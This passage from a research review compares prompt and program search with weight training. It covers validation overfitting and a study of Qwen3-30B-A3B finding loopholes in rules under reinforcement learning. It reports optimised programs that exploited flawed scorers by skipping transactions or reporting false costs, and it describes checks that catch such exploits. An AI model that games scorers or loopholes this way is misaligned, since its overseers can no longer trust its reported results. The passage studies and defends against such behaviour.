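√(0.35 · b / m)

where b is the number of bits that the search has taken from those examples. For the best of 8,000 candidates on 262 examples, the limit is about 13 points. For 200 keep-or-reject decisions on the same examples, it is 51 points. With 24,000 bits it exceeds 100 points, so it no longer rules anything out, though that doesn't mean the model will overfit.

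Chen gave DCPS larger budgets on three tasks, and the results differed:

- On HoVer, raising the budget from 620 to 7,068 rollouts improved test accuracy by 9 points with GPT-4.1 mini and by nearly 13 with Qwen3 8B.
- On HotpotQA, six times as many rollouts added nearly 5 points with GPT-4.1 mini and cost 1 point with Qwen3 8B.
- On LiveBench-Math, tripling the budget to 1,860 rollouts raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy. It left gaps of 21 and 13.5 points between them.

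These are mostly single runs, so the small changes could be chance. The runs do show that a larger budget can help on one task and hurt on another, even with the same search method.

Chen's largest gap was on IFBench, where a prompt scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test. Chen attributes this 45-point gap to choosing the luckiest prompt on a small validation set. But the budget and score are consistent with testing 20 prompts on 30 examples each, and by the formula, choosing the luckiest of these would inflate the score by at most about 22 points. The validation questions were therefore probably easier than the test questions, which would make the gap a poor measure of overfitting.

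The choice of validation examples can matter as much as their number. On AIME-2025, Chen found that using the first 15 questions for validation produced a prompt that scored 73.3% on validation and 46.0% on the test. With 15 random questions, the prompt scored 66.7% on validation and 55.3% on the test.

Most of the validation gain often carries over to new questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 runs that changed the prompt gained an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test. Validation accuracy improved in 12 of the runs, and in three of those the test score fell by one question.

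The danger is greatest when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also makes this point and derives tighter limits for prompts. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search with only five development examples found a prompt that scored 0.80 on them and 0.50 on the test.

### Search and weight training on the same reward

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is a rare comparison of search and weight training on the same reward. It used 72 simulated environments based on rules with loopholes. In each one, Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed strategies, and another language model simulated the results and scored each strategy. The prompt asked for high scores and didn't mention loopholes. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, a new rule closed it.

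The researchers gave four methods the same number of rollouts. Best-of-n generated all its strategies in one batch. Iterative prompting added the new rules to the prompt after each round but left the weights unchanged. The third method was an evolutionary search based on EvoPrompt, and the fourth was reinforcement learning. The table shows the average share of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
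|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, which came from real regulations that authorities later amended. It roughly matched evolutionary search on the synthetic rules and was clearly behind best-of-n on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that updating the weights helps the search reach loopholes that other methods miss, but the results in the table support this only for historical rules. They suggest that continuing to adapt after finding the first loophole is more useful there because the historical rules contain more loopholes than the artificial rules, which have a few planted ones.

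The methods had equal numbers of rollouts, but reinforcement learning uses about four times as much compute per token, so the other methods could have tried many more strategies with equal compute. On all three sets of rules, a language-model judge rated the strategies from evolutionary search as less specific and less feasible than those from reinforcement learning.

When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments, the best scores levelled off early, but training kept revealing new loopholes.

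More search can sometimes replace weight updates. Chen compared a method that trains its prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning with a version that keeps the model frozen. On *Instruction Induction* tasks, the trained version scored 48.7% after 30 passes through the data, and the frozen version scored 44.3%. After 100 passes, the frozen version reached 48.6%. This longer run took more than twice as many hours but cost $5.90 instead of $9.98, because it could use a cheaper chip. Chen didn't run the trained version for 100 passes, so it might have improved further.

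### Reading and reversing edits

People can read an edited prompt or program before they use it, which is much harder with a change to a model's weights. They can also compare versions, find the edit that caused a problem and remove it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps each agent's code and ancestry, so researchers can trace when a suspicious change appeared. A weight update can also be undone if someone saved the earlier weights, but it's hard to tell which part of the update caused the problem.

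Reading works best when the text is short. A person can read GEPA's longest prompt in minutes, but not thousands of programs with hundreds of lines each. Even when an edit is readable, its effect isn't always clear. Wahi notes that one line can change behaviour substantially while a long addition may do very little. Limiting the number of edits helps less than it seems to, because a single edit can replace a large block of text and many small ones can add up.

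Models can miss exploits too. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

Tests on new examples catch a prompt that has memorized old ones, but they may not catch a flaw in the scorer. The transaction scheduler could score just as well on 300 new transactions, because the scorer would still not check whether the scheduler had included them all. Oved and colleagues caught that exploit by rerunning the programs and counting the transactions. Rerunning the Cloudcast programs reproduced their false costs, which they found only by comparing the network data in each program's plan with the real network.

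These checks can take little compute. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if it would have become the best valid one so far, so each search needed about six re-runs instead of 200. They recommend recording during the search how much of the task each candidate completes, which would make the re-runs unnecessary.

Wahi also describes test cases whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives that wrong answer may have seen the answer key, so a pass prompts an investigation. Separate automatic checks can reject an edit even when a language-model reviewer approves it.

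If a company has trained a model on answers written with a bad prompt, the model may have learned the prompt's exploit, and removing the prompt won't undo that training.
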